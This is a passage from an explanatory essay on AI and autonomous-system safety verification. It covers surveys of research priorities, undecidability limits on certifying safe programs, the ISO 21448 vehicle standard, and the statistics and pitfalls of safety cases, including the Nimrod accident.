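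For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, and 53 did so. The highest-rated areas were mostly about evaluating and monitoring AI systems, not theory, but some of the top averages came from only three or four people. The ratings also favoured areas where $10 million could bring clear progress within two years, which puts long-term projects like modelling the physical world at a disadvantage.

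*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth for importance and outside the top six for cost-effectiveness. The paper describes it narrowly, as mechanisms that provably prevent specific dangerous actions, such as an AI system copying data out without authorisation. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that could profit from this recommendation. Both surveys fit the narrower position, but they are too small to settle much.

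### Safe programs that no checker can approve

Some theorems from 2026 concern a different problem, although they appear to threaten the whole project. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper who reads programs and decides which may run. A program must never perform one forbidden action, which he calls opening the safe.

Suppose a program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that no such number exists. The program is therefore safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so a certificate of its safety would prove the conjecture.

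The same trick works with any computation, because we can write a program that runs it and opens the safe if it ever finishes. A gatekeeper that could certify every safe program could therefore identify every computation that never finishes. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no checking procedure can do this. Unsafe programs are easier to identify, because anyone who runs one for long enough will see the safe open.

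A gatekeeper can still be useful if it refuses every program that lacks a proof. It will reject some safe programs, but most users don't need a program whose safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstacle comes from specially constructed programs, not typical ones. Dalrymple and colleagues need proofs only for the outputs they approve, so the theorem doesn't refute their proposal.

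The theorem limits which programs can have a proof. It doesn't address validity, because Pérez-Acle assumes that the gatekeeper knows the rules and that the surroundings never change, so φ is true and ψ is settled from the start. The robot that took the earring had a proof, and the problem was what that proof covered.

Hasan (2026) claims a broader limit in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The paper encodes each case, meaning an input, an output and a policy, as a string of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan concludes that once the complexity of cases passes some threshold, no fixed verifier can certify every case that complies with the policy.

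Hasan's proof shows only that, beyond some threshold of complexity, a verifier can't prove for any particular case both that it complies and that it is that complex. The difficulty could lie entirely in proving the complexity. Suppose a policy requires only that the last bit of the output be 0. Compliant cases can have any complexity, but a verifier can certify that each one complies by checking that bit. Hasan also recommends attaching a separate proof to each case, which would be impossible if the verifier's rules allowed no proof of compliance.

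### Vehicles that work as designed

Car makers have to deal with wrong assumptions and incomplete requirements whether or not they can prove anything. The international standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from electrical and electronic faults. Another, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, which engineers call the safety of the intended functionality.

Suppose a car's emergency braking system mistakes a life-size picture of a pedestrian on the back of a bus for a real person. The camera is working and the software follows its specification, yet the car brakes hard in fast traffic. Under ISO 21448, the maker has to look for hazards like this and for misuse it could reasonably foresee, such as a driver falling asleep because the car seems to steer itself.

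The standard divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers deal with known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive itself. They look for unknown ones by analysing the system's weaknesses and testing it in simulations and on real roads. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Searching for unknown hazards addresses both kinds of validity failure. It can reveal that an assumption in φ is false or that ψ omits something people care about, and the engineers don't have to decide which. But nobody can count the hazards that remain unknown. If testers stop finding new ones, the car may have few left, or the testers may be driving on roads where the remaining hazards don't appear.

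### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Engineers break the main claim into smaller ones and give the evidence for each, along with the assumptions it depends on. When a theorem is part of the evidence, they also have to argue that φ is true where the system will work and that ψ covers the harms that matter.

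Dalrymple and colleagues want safety cases to include numbers, and they accept numbers from tests as well as proofs. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing a human to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is fairly weak evidence, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure. Over three million miles, the chance would fall to 5%.

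The inference also assumes that future roads will resemble the test roads. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that once other drivers get used to self-driving cars, they may drive more aggressively around them. The cars' own presence would then have made the assumption false. If the safety case lists the assumption, someone can recheck it after a year.

Calculations that combine several components need the same care. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only one time in a million. But if fog hides one pedestrian in 10,000 from both sensors, the true rate is at least 100 times as high. A reviewer can question the assumption of independence only if the safety argument states it.

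Writing a safety case doesn't ensure that anyone looks for such problems. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found it was full of errors. The people preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave recommended calling such documents "risk cases" to direct their writers' attention to the dangers.
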